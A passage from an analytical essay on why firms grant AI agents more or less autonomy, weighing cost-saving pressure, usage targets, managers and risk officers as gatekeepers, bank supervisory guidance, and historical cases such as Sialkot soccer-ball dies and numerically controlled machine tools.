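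A good deal of evidence points the other way. Economists at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and Duke University surveyed more than 700 corporate executives, mostly finance chiefs, in late 2025 and early 2026 (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*). The executives ranked better productivity above lower labor costs as a reason to invest in AI. They said AI had a negligible effect on headcount in 2025 and expected an effect close to zero in 2026, although large companies expected a 0.8% reduction. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier survey of Goldman Sachs bankers, in which 47% thought their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, and only a fifth thought they used it mainly to cut costs.

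Firms are unlikely to spread an average staff cut of 0.8% evenly. An even cut of that size wouldn't force many managers to raise an agent's limit, but if a company employs 5% of its people in clerical jobs and makes the whole cut there, the clerical teams, who also review invoices, lose 16% of their staff. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms expected routine clerical work to make up a shrinking share of their workforce, and that larger firms and those investing more in AI were more likely to reduce it.

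In the same survey, executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but Baslandze and colleagues calculated a much smaller gain from changes in revenue and employment. John Graham, one of the economists, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity executives were seeing was more a wish than an established fact. The difference may be partly because better work takes time to raise revenue. In the meantime, a director who budgets for the 1.8% gain has promised savings that don't yet show up in the accounts, which could leave a gap in the budget.

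Many expected cuts don't happen. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents a year later reported a reduction. By then, 39% expected a reduction in the following year. This weakens the argument, since firms don't lose reviewers to budget cuts that are never made. Executives seem more confident about next year's savings than last year's results justify, and they differ in how soon they act on that confidence.

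### AI as the official reason for a layoff

Layoff statistics seem to offer a way to measure the pressure. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, although Blumenfeld reports that total announced cuts fell by 41%.

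November's figure was more than 16 times October's. Agents did not improve that much in a month, so the jump mostly reflects when a few large employers made their announcements. But Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI and were tying it to long-term plans for how work gets done.

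Employers give a different account on official forms. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if technological innovation or automation contributed. After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them. A company might leave the box empty to avoid awkward questions, since ticking it means having to name the technology. A company might also mention AI to investors because it sounds like a better reason for layoffs than weak sales. The two sets of statements come from different groups of employers, so comparing them can't show which is more accurate.

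Critics accuse executives of "AI washing" when they blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Angelo quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that some of this was happening, alongside some real displacement. Individual cases can be hard to classify. McEachran reports that Monday.com, a software company, announced more than 600 job cuts, about 20% of its workforce, as part of an "AI-driven growth strategy". Its co-chief executive then said that the purpose wasn't to reduce costs or replace people with AI.

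Broader data also point to other causes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found in monthly unemployment-insurance records that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in its Global 1200 index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, far too many for AI alone to explain.

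An agent's autonomy depends less on the official reason for a layoff than on what happens to the work afterwards. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) relays advice from Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast that a plan should name the work AI changes. Without that detail, we can't tell from the announcement what an agent has taken over. A layoff unrelated to AI could still raise autonomy, because the remaining staff have more to do and an executive who has told investors that AI will do the work has some reason to make it true.

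However, investors don't seem to reward these announcements reliably. Ma and his colleagues found that the average stock-market reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor became sharply more negative after such layoffs. Frightened employees may be slower to use agents, so a firm that cuts staff too early could end up delegating less.

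### Usage targets

Managers can also apply pressure through usage targets, which are goals for how many employees use AI, how often, or with what output. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that employees who want a promotion have to adopt AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *If you want to get promoted*). TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026) adds that the consulting firm tracks how often some senior employees log in to its AI tools each week, with exemptions for certain European locations and contracts.

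Several large employers now consider AI use when they evaluate staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*, eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, the careers site Built In, and BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*.

| Employer | What it looks at | Where it counts | Source |
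|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Weekly log-ins by some senior staff | Promotions | TechRepublic |
| KPMG | How well staff met the firm's AI objectives | Annual reviews | Bloomberg Government |
| Meta | "AI-driven impact"; dashboards show adoption by team | Performance reviews | Built In, eWeek |
| Microsoft's developer division | Employees' own figures for how they apply AI | Performance reviews | Built In |
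| Shopify | Answers to questions about AI use | Performance and peer reviews | BetaKit |

The practice has spread beyond a few enthusiasts. Barth (2026), in *Google, Meta, Amazon*, summarized Wall Street Journal reporting that companies with as few as 300 employees had begun to enforce AI use, and that some refused to hire people who couldn't show they were good at it.

All of these measure adoption. A consultant who logs in every week to have an agent draft slides meets Accenture's target whether they check every line or send the draft straight to the client. A clerk who approves every payment the invoice agent proposes is using AI all day, but the agent still can't pay anyone by itself. Requiring approvals could even make a target easier to meet, because each one brings a person back to the tool.

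Usage targets might still raise autonomy indirectly. If a firm counts the output employees produce with AI, each human approval slows that output. If it counts only log-ins, the effect should be weaker, though employees may hand AI tasks they would otherwise have kept. So not every usage target puts pressure on firms to remove human checks.

### Workers who delegate to save themselves effort

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), employees delegate too much to AI without any order from above. The AI does very well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar, and employees can't tell which kind they are facing.

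The value to the organization of relying on the AI for a task is

1 − *v* ÷ *q*,

where *v* is the AI's expected squared error on the task and *q* is higher when mistakes are cheap. A value of 0 means that the organization would do just as well without the AI. Since the worker can't see *v* for each task, she goes by its average. Gans defines a reliability ratio *R* as *q* divided by that average, so relying on the AI blindly is worth 1 − 1 ÷ *R*. The organization gains if *R* is above 1 and loses if it is below.

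Doing the task herself would cost the worker effort, which Gans writes as *c*ₑ. She delegates whenever

1 − 1 ÷ *R* ≥ −*c*ₑ, or equivalently *R* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *c*ₑ).

If her effort is worth 0.25, she will delegate whenever *R* is at least 0.8, although the organization wants her to delegate only when *R* is at least 1. When *R* is 0.9, the organization loses about 0.11 if she delegates, but she saves 0.25 in effort, so she hands the task over. In the model, she gives the organization's losses full weight but also counts her own effort.

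Benchmarks can hide the problem. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 meters and 8 meters, where the long spans sag and are dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but someone at a random point on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on a long span, so the average span people experience is 6.8 meters. A benchmark that weights each span equally will therefore make the AI look safer than it is in use. In the basic version of Gans's model, the reliability ratio workers experience is only half the benchmark ratio. Our worker would over-delegate when the benchmark ratio was between 1.6 and 2, and her managers, who adopt the AI at any benchmark ratio above 1, would see no reason to worry.

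In the model, a usage target would be an extra reward for delegating. Gans doesn't include one in the equations, but if using the AI brought the worker recognition worth another 0.15, she would delegate down to a ratio of about 0.71. He describes a pattern in which management sees strong benchmark results and orders people to use the AI, workers under pressure delegate tasks they shouldn't, and trust collapses after the resulting mistakes.

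In Gans's model, the worker relies on the AI's answer without checking it, so the model describes autonomy, which log-in counts don't measure. If the firm's written policy still requires her to check, the agent has gained autonomy in practice that nobody granted. But the model is theoretical, and Gans gives no data on the size of the effect. The survey of Microsoft developers fits the model in one respect, since they were more willing to let AI make decisions when a task was mentally demanding.

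Gans's result also depends on assuming that only the worker bears the burden of her effort. If she uses the time she saves by delegating to do other work for the firm, the firm should count that time too, and the two thresholds become the same. Delegation that looks excessive in the model could then be a sensible use of her time. The firm loses if she does nothing useful with the saved time, or if the AI's mistakes do more damage than that time is worth.

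### When savings pressure helps the firm

Saving money is a good reason to remove a check. If the invoice agent's error rate fell to one in 1,000, each $4 review would prevent only $0.60 of losses, and keeping the reviews would cost the firm $34,000 a month. The risk officer would still defend the reviews, while a manager with a savings target would push to remove them, which would be the right decision.

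So the same pressure can correct too much caution or remove a check that the firm needs, depending on the error rate. But the firm learns the error rate from the clerks' reviews. If it stops the reviews without replacing them, it loses its count of mistakes just when mistakes matter more. Auditing a sample would let the firm keep estimating the error rate at a fraction of the cost, but that also needs a budget. In Gans's model, human review is worth most when a system is almost good enough, which is also when firms most often argue about whether to roll it out.

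A firm can cut staff without giving its AI agent more autonomy. It might still require a person to approve every payment but have half as many clerks to do it. The agent's formal authority stays the same, but hurried clerks miss more mistakes, and the weaker oversight may do as much damage as a higher limit on what the agent can pay without approval. The firm might also need fewer clerks because it has fewer invoices, pays its suppliers later or sends the work to a contractor.

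There is little direct evidence on autonomy. In a separate Gartner survey that Angelo describes, 27% of chief executives and other business leaders expected AI to make decisions with minimal or no human involvement, while about a third expected it only to help people decide. These are expectations, and the survey doesn't connect them to savings. Paul Fipps, a senior ServiceNow executive, said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering 'life-changing' results with AI agents*). His claim is about human approval of agents' actions, which makes it more relevant than most layoff figures, but his company profits when customers use more agents. Dayos is still the clearest example of supervision costs affecting permissions, because it counted the practicality of human review among the criteria for its IT agent.

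Firms should be able to collect better evidence fairly easily. An agent's payment limit and approval rules are software settings, and changes to them normally leave a dated record. A firm could compare those dates with its budget cuts and with the agent's measured error rate. If limits tended to go up soon after a department lost staff, with no improvement in the error rate, savings pressure would be the likely cause. The earned-trust view would explain the increases better if they came after the error rate fell and before the staff cuts.

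## The case that middle managers and risk departments hold autonomy back

A savings target leads to a higher limit for an agent only if someone lower in the organization changes the setting. The accounts payable manager and the risk officer who must approve the change may both prefer to keep the current limit. If such people usually get their way, agents will have less autonomy than their reliability justifies. Objections from middle managers and compliance departments would then explain part of what Anthropic calls a deployment overhang.

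### Headcount and pay

Firms often set a manager's grade and pay partly by the number of people she manages. *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) reports that everyone Clark asked in human resources agreed that a firm couldn't cut the pay of a manager who had replaced half her staff with dozens of agents. She would have saved the firm a lot of money, as long as the agents didn't run up huge bills for tokens.

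That protects a manager's current salary but does less for her next promotion, or for her application to a firm where grade still depends on how many people a manager oversees. The head of human resources at Altana, a supply-chain software company with about 300 employees, told Clark that the company would have to rethink how it calculates pay. If every employee runs a workforce of agents, one could argue that they all have management duties, but being a manager is worth less if everyone is one.

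Supervising agents can also be hard work. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises companies on the future of work, told Clark he had heard people say engineers should run ten agents at once. He called this an enormous mental load and limits himself to two or three. A manager who replaces six clerks with twenty agents could end up doing a more tiring job at a lower grade.

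A middle manager's own job may be at risk too. *Beyond automation* (Neely, 2026) summarizes INSEAD research on about 3,000 large US public companies between 2010 and 2019. Companies had fewer managers per employee after they adopted coordination tools such as Jira and Slack. Those tools are not AI agents, and the companies may have been changing in other ways. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI, using a theoretical model of a firm that minimizes its costs, including the cost of risk. The firm ends up with fewer layers, and under some conditions its middle managers are especially easy to replace. The model leaves out political responses, so it explains why a manager might fear for her job but can't show whether she could protect it.

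The break-even rule can include this interest. Let *h* be what losing clerks costs the manager in pay and standing, per invoice and in the same units as her credit for savings. She now drops the check when

*s* × *c* > *b* × *p* × *d* × *L* + *h*.

With full credit and half the blame, she weighs a $4 saving against $3 of losses, so she keeps the review if *h* is above $1. The review prevents $6 of losses per invoice, so her attachment to her clerks happens to help the firm. If the agent's error rate falls to one in 1,000, she answers for only $0.30 of losses and keeps the review only if *h* is above $3.70. In that case, the review costs the firm $3.40 more per invoice than the losses it prevents, and it mainly benefits her position.

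### An experiment with 2,000 managers

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how managers react to the prospect of job losses. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and United Kingdom who supervised at least one employee, from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. Each person watched one of three randomly assigned videos, each about two minutes long. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, another summarized research on how AI raises productivity, and the third summarized evidence that it displaces workers. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing.

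Those who saw the job displacement video scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than the neutral-video group on intentions to adopt AI and argue for it at work. About two in three scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had made no difference. The productivity video had no detectable average effect, and Merritt and colleagues could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

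In Colaiacovo and Koning's experiment, by contrast, good news about AI's performance did make startup founders more willing to delegate. The difference may be that the managers had already heard the good news, rather than that founders keep the savings and managers do not. About 70% of the managers expected their teams to use more AI over the next year, and only 13% thought AI would mainly displace labor. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the productivity video did raise willingness to argue for it, by around 0.2 standard deviations.

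It is also unclear whether the managers were protecting their own position. The displacement video reduced adoption plans more among managers who had expected to hire more people, which fits the idea that they were guarding their headcount. But it also lowered staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations overall, which one would not expect from managers who wanted bigger teams. Merritt and colleagues see a general retreat toward the status quo. Managers who saw the video thought AI had fewer benefits and more risks, and these two changes in belief explained the fall in adoption plans about equally. Some may have planned to adopt less AI because they now thought it was a worse idea.

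The experiment measured participants' intentions a few minutes after they watched a video, not how much authority they later gave an agent. Adopting an agent is different from letting it act alone. A manager worried about her clerks could bring in the invoice agent and require the clerks to approve every payment. This would protect their jobs and meet a usage target, and her survey answers would still show a strong intention to adopt.

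### What the soccer-ball cutters told their bosses

People who dislike a new technology may be able to block it just by reporting that it doesn't work. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) found workers doing this in soccer-ball factories in Sialkot, Pakistan.

The researchers had invented a die, a metal tool for cutting panels, that got more pentagons out of each sheet of artificial leather. The die cut a firm's total costs by about 1%, according to the 2014 draft by Atkin and colleagues, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. They gave it to 35 firms in May 2012. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

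More than 90% of firms in the industry paid their cutters by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first, and they gained nothing from the leather it saved. Owners who weren't using the die most often told researchers that their cutters were unwilling. Visits to the factories suggested that some cutters had misinformed owners about its value. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, reports that firm size, product quality, and the ability of workers and managers did not explain which firms adopted the die.

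In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer at some of the firms a bonus of about a month's pay if they showed the owner that they could use the die. Five of the 13 firms in this group that had not yet adopted the die then did so, while none of the 13 comparable firms without the offer adopted it. The two bonuses came to $270, and the median firm stood to save about $493 a month, so an owner who paid the bonuses would have recovered the money in under three weeks.

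Like the cutters, the manager of accounts payable has information her boss lacks. She knows how the agent handles awkward invoices, while the finance director mostly knows what she and the vendor tell him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she can have real authority over a limit that he formally sets. Amit Khandelwal, one of the soccer-ball researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that firms may have to share the benefits of a technology with workers to get truthful answers about it. A promise that her job grade won't fall if her team shrinks might be enough to get them from this manager.

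The median soccer-ball firm had 16 employees, the same as the average startup in the founders' experiment. Small firms can therefore have these conflicts too, although a founder who works beside her staff may be harder to mislead.

The comparison with AI agents has limits. The second experiment covered only a few dozen firms. The die also had clear net benefits for nearly all of them, and a badly cut panel costs very little. Nobody can say the same about letting an agent pay suppliers, so a manager's doubts about the agent deserve more weight than a cutter's doubts about the die. Employees may also object more to an agent that grades their work than to one that pays invoices. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* which found that workers push back when bots get authority over people.

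### Getting an agent approved in a bank

Regulated firms usually organize risk management into three "lines". The first is the business departments, which run the agents and own the risks. The second is risk and compliance, whose staff set the rules, question the business's assessments and can sometimes block a launch. The third is internal audit, which checks afterwards whether the first two did their jobs and normally reports to the board. Auditors usually stay out of approvals, because otherwise they would be auditing their own decisions.

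Suppose a bank wants the invoice agent to pay bills of up to $667 without human approval. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists steps that US banks may take, and a cautious bank might combine them as follows.

1. Accounts payable writes down what the agent is for, which systems and data it can use, what it can do there, and when a person must review or suspend it.
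2. The department rates how bad a failure would be, including whether anyone could reverse it, and the risk department challenges the rating.
3. Someone independent of the project tests the agent.
4. The bank decides whether a person will approve each payment beforehand or monitor the agent with the power to step in.
5. The agent goes into an inventory under a named owner, and an executive with the right authority approves it.
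6. After launch, staff monitor the average error rate and also look for rare events that could do serious harm. A higher limit or a new model sends the agent back to the beginning.

Each approval step gives someone a chance to reject a proposal or delay it for a month by not responding. But the risk department relies on descriptions written by the people seeking approval. If it receives 40 proposals a quarter and has time to investigate only four properly, the business departments may in effect decide the other 36.

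### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors have given risk officers plenty of principles to cite but few rules about agents. On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, leaves banks to choose controls for such systems through their own risk management.

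Even for the models it covers, the new guidance gives risk staff less to rely on. RiskTemplate (2026), citing Orrick, notes that the guidance no longer prescribes separate reporting lines for the people who validate models, though it keeps the principle of independence. KPMG adds that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. American Banker's commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts the old concern about bad models with a new recognition that not using models is also risky. Risk officers now have to persuade people that a control is a good idea when they can no longer point to a requirement for it.

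In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for bank examiners that covers agents. It uses the US government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence." The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and notes that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. This supports a risk officer who objects to the payment limit, however good the agent is. But Morrison Foerster emphasizes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and most of its recommendations say what a bank "may" do.

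International guidance is similar. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, proposes 12 practices, including human oversight suited to a system's risk and autonomy. The board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, does not intend them as an international standard. In its response to the consultation, Certavixx Technologies praises the report's specific controls for agents, such as a second authorization for financial transactions, a list of prohibited actions and a kill switch. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* emphasizes the doubts raised in the report about human review at scale. Risk officers who want a person to approve everything will find little support in this guidance.

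Singapore has gone a little further. Its central bank issued AI risk-management guidelines in October that take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). They cover AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*), but the bank will consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

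Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, asked why a firm would give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The break-even rule could justify looser limits if the agent made fewer mistakes or its mistakes were easier to reverse. Still, Menon's question puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the looser limit, as a risk officer would want.

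Vague guidance may also slow firms down. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents US retail banks, told the White House's science office that unclear regulation and other organizational factors created barriers to AI. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is plausible. Officers who don't know what an examiner will accept may find it safest to wait. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European supervisors are scrutinizing banks' agents, so officers also have reason to expect questions.

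### The officer who never drops a check

The risk officer in the earlier example got a tenth of the credit for savings, so he would eventually give up the clerks' review, once the agent erred on fewer than one invoice in 1,500. Now suppose he gets no credit at all, so that *s* = 0. He drops the check only when

0 > *b* × *p* × *d* × *L*.

The right-hand side is positive as long as the agent sometimes makes costly mistakes, the clerks sometimes catch them, and he takes some of the blame for those they miss. He will therefore keep the check, whatever it costs, as long as the error rate is above zero.

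The officer has no reason to stop at one check, either. A second clerk who caught 60% of the errors the first one missed would prevent $2.40 of losses per invoice at a cost of $4, and a third would prevent $0.96 at the same cost. The officer would welcome both, even though the firm would lose money on each. He also bears none of the cost of delay. If the agent errs on one invoice in 1,000, each extra month of study costs the firm $34,000 in unnecessary reviews. His caution can sometimes benefit the firm, though. At an error rate of 1%, the same delay saves it $20,000 a month.

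The firm could give him a share of the savings equal to his share of the blame. That would align his interest with the firm's on paper, but he would also gain from any check he removed, and the firm might lose the one person with a clear reason to object. A fixed number of reviews may work better, though someone else would have to set it. With 5,000 reviews a month for 10,000 invoices, he would use them where the expected loss was greatest, such as on large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. The firm would want the same, so his lack of interest in savings would no longer matter.

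In practice, most officers have some stake in savings. Many get a bonus that depends partly on profits, and most don't want a reputation for blocking everything. An officer who has objected in writing may also escape blame when the agent fails, which brings his share of it, *b*, close to zero too. He then has little reason to fight for the check, because the written objection protects him whether or not anyone acts on it.

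### Why the veto may be weak

An objection can count for less when it comes late. If the risk officer first hears about the invoice agent a week before launch, the finance director may already have promised the board $20,000 a month and moved half the clerks to other work. Refusing would then break a promise made by someone more senior. Neely observes that whoever configures an agent, usually a project team with a local problem to solve, often decides how it affects authority in the organization. Those choices may be hard to undo by the time the proposal reaches the risk department.

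According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before first use, but can make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other controls. The guidance, issued in April, doesn't apply to agents, but a bank that adopted its rules for them would probably adopt the exception too. Project teams could then use the exception to deploy agents before validation, since teams with a launch date tend to consider their needs urgent.

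Money can matter as much as timing, because a risk department brings in no revenue and its budget may depend on executives whose projects it reviews. A risk officer who rejects too many projects can expect questions about what his department contributes. Separate reporting lines are meant to protect him, so a bank that takes advantage of the looser April guidance could weaken his position without changing his formal powers. Banks do seem to be hiring, though. Clark cites figures from the labor-data company Draup showing that bank job advertisements related to "responsible AI" rose by about 660% in a year. The percentage doesn't show how many jobs that is, or whether the new staff are meant to question projects or speed up their approval.

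An approval can also do little more than record a decision others have already made. The record may still be useful with an examiner, an insurer or a court, but a person's name on a form is poor evidence that they could have refused. A better test would compare the limits business departments request with the limits they get. If the two are almost always the same, either the business departments are good at anticipating objections or the risk department has little real authority.

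Firms rarely count the agents their risk departments reject or delay, or publish such figures, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The Financial Stability Board finds that banks are adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management but more cautiously in core front-office decisions, partly because the systems are hard to explain. This caution could come from risk departments that save their objections for important cases, or equally from the people who run lending being careful without being told.

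Large companies have the most middle managers and the biggest compliance departments, so if resistance from these groups were the main obstacle, large companies should lag. According to McKinsey figures that Clark cites, 40% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion now use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller companies has stalled at 22%. This is a rough test, because large companies also have more money and more engineers, and using agents widely doesn't mean letting them act alone. Still, managers and risk officers at large companies have evidently not kept agents out.

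### Agents that nobody approved

Employees can avoid the approval process. A clerk might connect a personal AI assistant to her work email and let it answer suppliers, or a department might start using an agent included in software the firm already pays for. These agents act without the firm having granted them any autonomy. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says a bank's first inventory of its AI is always longer than expected. This is only a consultant's impression, and some of the forgotten systems are probably harmless. Unapproved use is also hard to survey, because respondents would have to admit to breaking a rule.

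An unapproved agent is hard to oversee even if it makes no more mistakes than an approved one. Microsoft's Payables Agent has its own identity in the records, but when an assistant works through a clerk's login, its actions are recorded as hers. The risk department doesn't know the agent exists, so it can't audit a sample of the agent's work or switch it off.

A strict risk officer can make this problem worse. If he approves the invoice agent on the condition that a clerk reviews its work, the errors that slip through cost an average of $4 per invoice. If he refuses and the department quietly uses the agent without review, errors cost an average of $10 per invoice the agent handles. Ignoring the mistakes people make on the remaining invoices, refusing lowers losses only if the department uses the agent for less than 40% of its invoices.

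The officer's own incentives may still favor refusal above that point. He shares the blame if an approved agent pays a fraudster, but if the clerk was using an unapproved one, he can point to the policy she broke. A firm could therefore have very strict formal limits and a good deal of unsupervised delegation, while the officer's record looks excellent.

Faster approval for low-risk uses would reduce the temptation. A firm could sort requests as Dayos does, by handling password resets separately from riskier IT requests. An officer who clears the harmless requests in a day also has more time to review the payment agent, and employees have less reason to hide what they are doing.

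### When the objection is right

A manager who says the agent isn't ready may be right, because she sees the invoices that went wrong, while executives see an average and a vendor's presentation. Business Age's *AI managers and the accountability gap* concedes that many firms have too many layers of management and that AI can absorb much of the coordination work. But it argues that managers accumulate judgment, and that firms that cut managers without distinguishing this judgment from overhead will suffer for it later. The article is an opinion piece without data, but the soccer-ball study shows how much owners can depend on what the people using a tool tell them. The cutters in that study misled the owners, but a manager in the same position could give executives an accurate warning.

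One result from Merritt and colleagues counts slightly against this defense. In the group that saw the neutral video, managers who had AI training or whose teams often used AI were more willing to adopt it and argue for it. If most objections came from firsthand knowledge of failures, one might expect the managers with the most AI experience to object more. But managers who like AI are also more likely to seek training in it and to use it, so the comparison is weak evidence.

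Executives can check an objection without guessing the motive. They can ask the manager which invoices the agent gets wrong, then test it on several hundred old ones of that kind. They can also guarantee that she will keep her job grade and ask again. If she was only worried about her headcount, her objection should fade. In Sialkot, eight of the 13 firms still didn't adopt the die after the bonus offer, so bad incentives may not have been the only obstacle there either.

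Suppose the manager says that the agent can't handle invoices in foreign currencies, which make up 2% of the total, and a test shows that it gets 30% of them wrong. Since its overall error rate is 1%, it must get only about 0.4% of the other invoices wrong, which is below the firm's break-even point of 0.67%. The firm should keep the clerks' review for the 200 foreign-currency invoices each month and drop it for the other 9,800. It would save $39,200 in reviews and lose another $24,000 to errors, for a net gain of $15,200 a month. Taking her objection seriously would lead the firm to let the agent pay 98% of invoices on its own.

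## The case that automation choices settle who controls the work

Suppose the firm still has clerks review foreign-currency invoices and lets the agent pay the rest. It also has to decide who can change that rule. The agent will pay the same invoices on the first day whoever that is. Clerks who can add a troublesome supplier to the review list themselves have partial control of the agent, but if they have to ask a central AI team, that team controls it.

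Some historians and sociologists of technology argue that several designs could often do a job well enough, and that firms choose among them partly for the control each gives to a particular group. A powerful group gets the design that suits it, money for improvements goes to it, and after a few years the other designs look like technical failures.

Pressure to cut costs can explain why a firm picks the cheapest design. If the control argument is right, managers will also sometimes pay more for a design, or accept a less reliable one, because it takes decisions away from the people doing the work.

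### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The best-known evidence concerns machine tools, such as lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, compares two methods that American engineers developed in the 1940s to automate these machines.

With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus around a template, while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. On playback, the machine repeated the movements and cut another copy. By 1947, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE), had a working system accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Each new part needed a new recording, so a factory would still have needed good machinists, though fewer of them.

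With numerical control, nobody had to make the part first. A programmer in an office worked out every movement of the cutting tool from the drawing and put the instructions on tape as numbers. The idea grew out of work by John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter blades. His engineers calculated 200 points along a curve instead of the usual 17, and a machine operator used a list of their coordinates to drill a hole at each point. Parsons then wanted punched cards to position the drill so that the operator couldn't make mistakes.

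Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a loom that weaves from punched cards. Both methods let a less skilled worker run the machine once a tape existed. They differed in who made the tape, and whoever made it decided the speed and order of the cuts.

### What the Air Force and MIT wanted

The US Air Force needed new wing sections that were very hard to machine by conventional methods. In 1949 it gave Parsons a $200,000 contract to build an automatic milling machine. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a subcontractor, expecting it to supply one component. The laboratory was also building a digital computer, and it turned the project into a showcase for digital control. It demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

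Thomas Edwards, the Air Force specialist who monitored the project, argued for recording movements instead. He thought it would be cheaper for machine tools because it didn't need a fast computer or thousands of calculations per part. According to Noble, Edwards convinced his immediate superior, but more senior Air Force officials felt they had already put too much money into MIT's approach to try something different.

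By 1955 only three numerical control systems existed, and machine-tool builders were reluctant to invest in more. The Air Force then ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, had them installed in its contractors' factories at public expense and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. By one estimate, public spending on the technology had by then exceeded $62 million. Most of the companies that might have preferred something simpler weren't paying for the development.

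This episode fits the control argument only loosely, because a military customer and a university laboratory made the early choice, rather than firms deciding how to run their own shop floors. The Air Force liked the idea of shortening the chain of command between engineer and machine, but it also wanted parts that machinists couldn't make.

### Why record-playback lost

GE's engineers recalled control as one reason their record-playback system failed. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of the machine's speed and output, while numerical control gave that power to management. "Why shouldn't we have control over it?" he asked. GE sold one record-playback system, for an aircraft milling machine, and the builders soon converted it to use tapes made from numerical data.

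Troup and his colleagues were recalling decisions from decades earlier, and Noble wrote the book as a contribution to the labor movement, so their remarks deserve some caution. GE's labor relations are also inconclusive evidence, because the company began developing record-playback after a bitter strike had closed its plants in early 1946, and much the same managers were in charge.

Noble also reports technical and commercial reasons for the failure. The system copied any error in the template, and its motors added more during both recording and playback. It had about 200 electronic tubes, which worried factory managers. GE showed visitors an unfinished version, and it tried to sell the system to machine-tool builders, so many factories that might have used it never heard of it.

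The most serious technical objection is that record-playback could only reproduce what a machinist or a template could already do. In 1951 the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted a milling machine that could move in five directions at once, faster than an operator could manage. A record-playback design won the order because its builders planned to record slowly from templates and play the tape back at higher speed, but by 1955 they had switched to numerical data. For complicated aircraft parts, there were strong technical reasons to use numerical control, whoever ended up running the machine.

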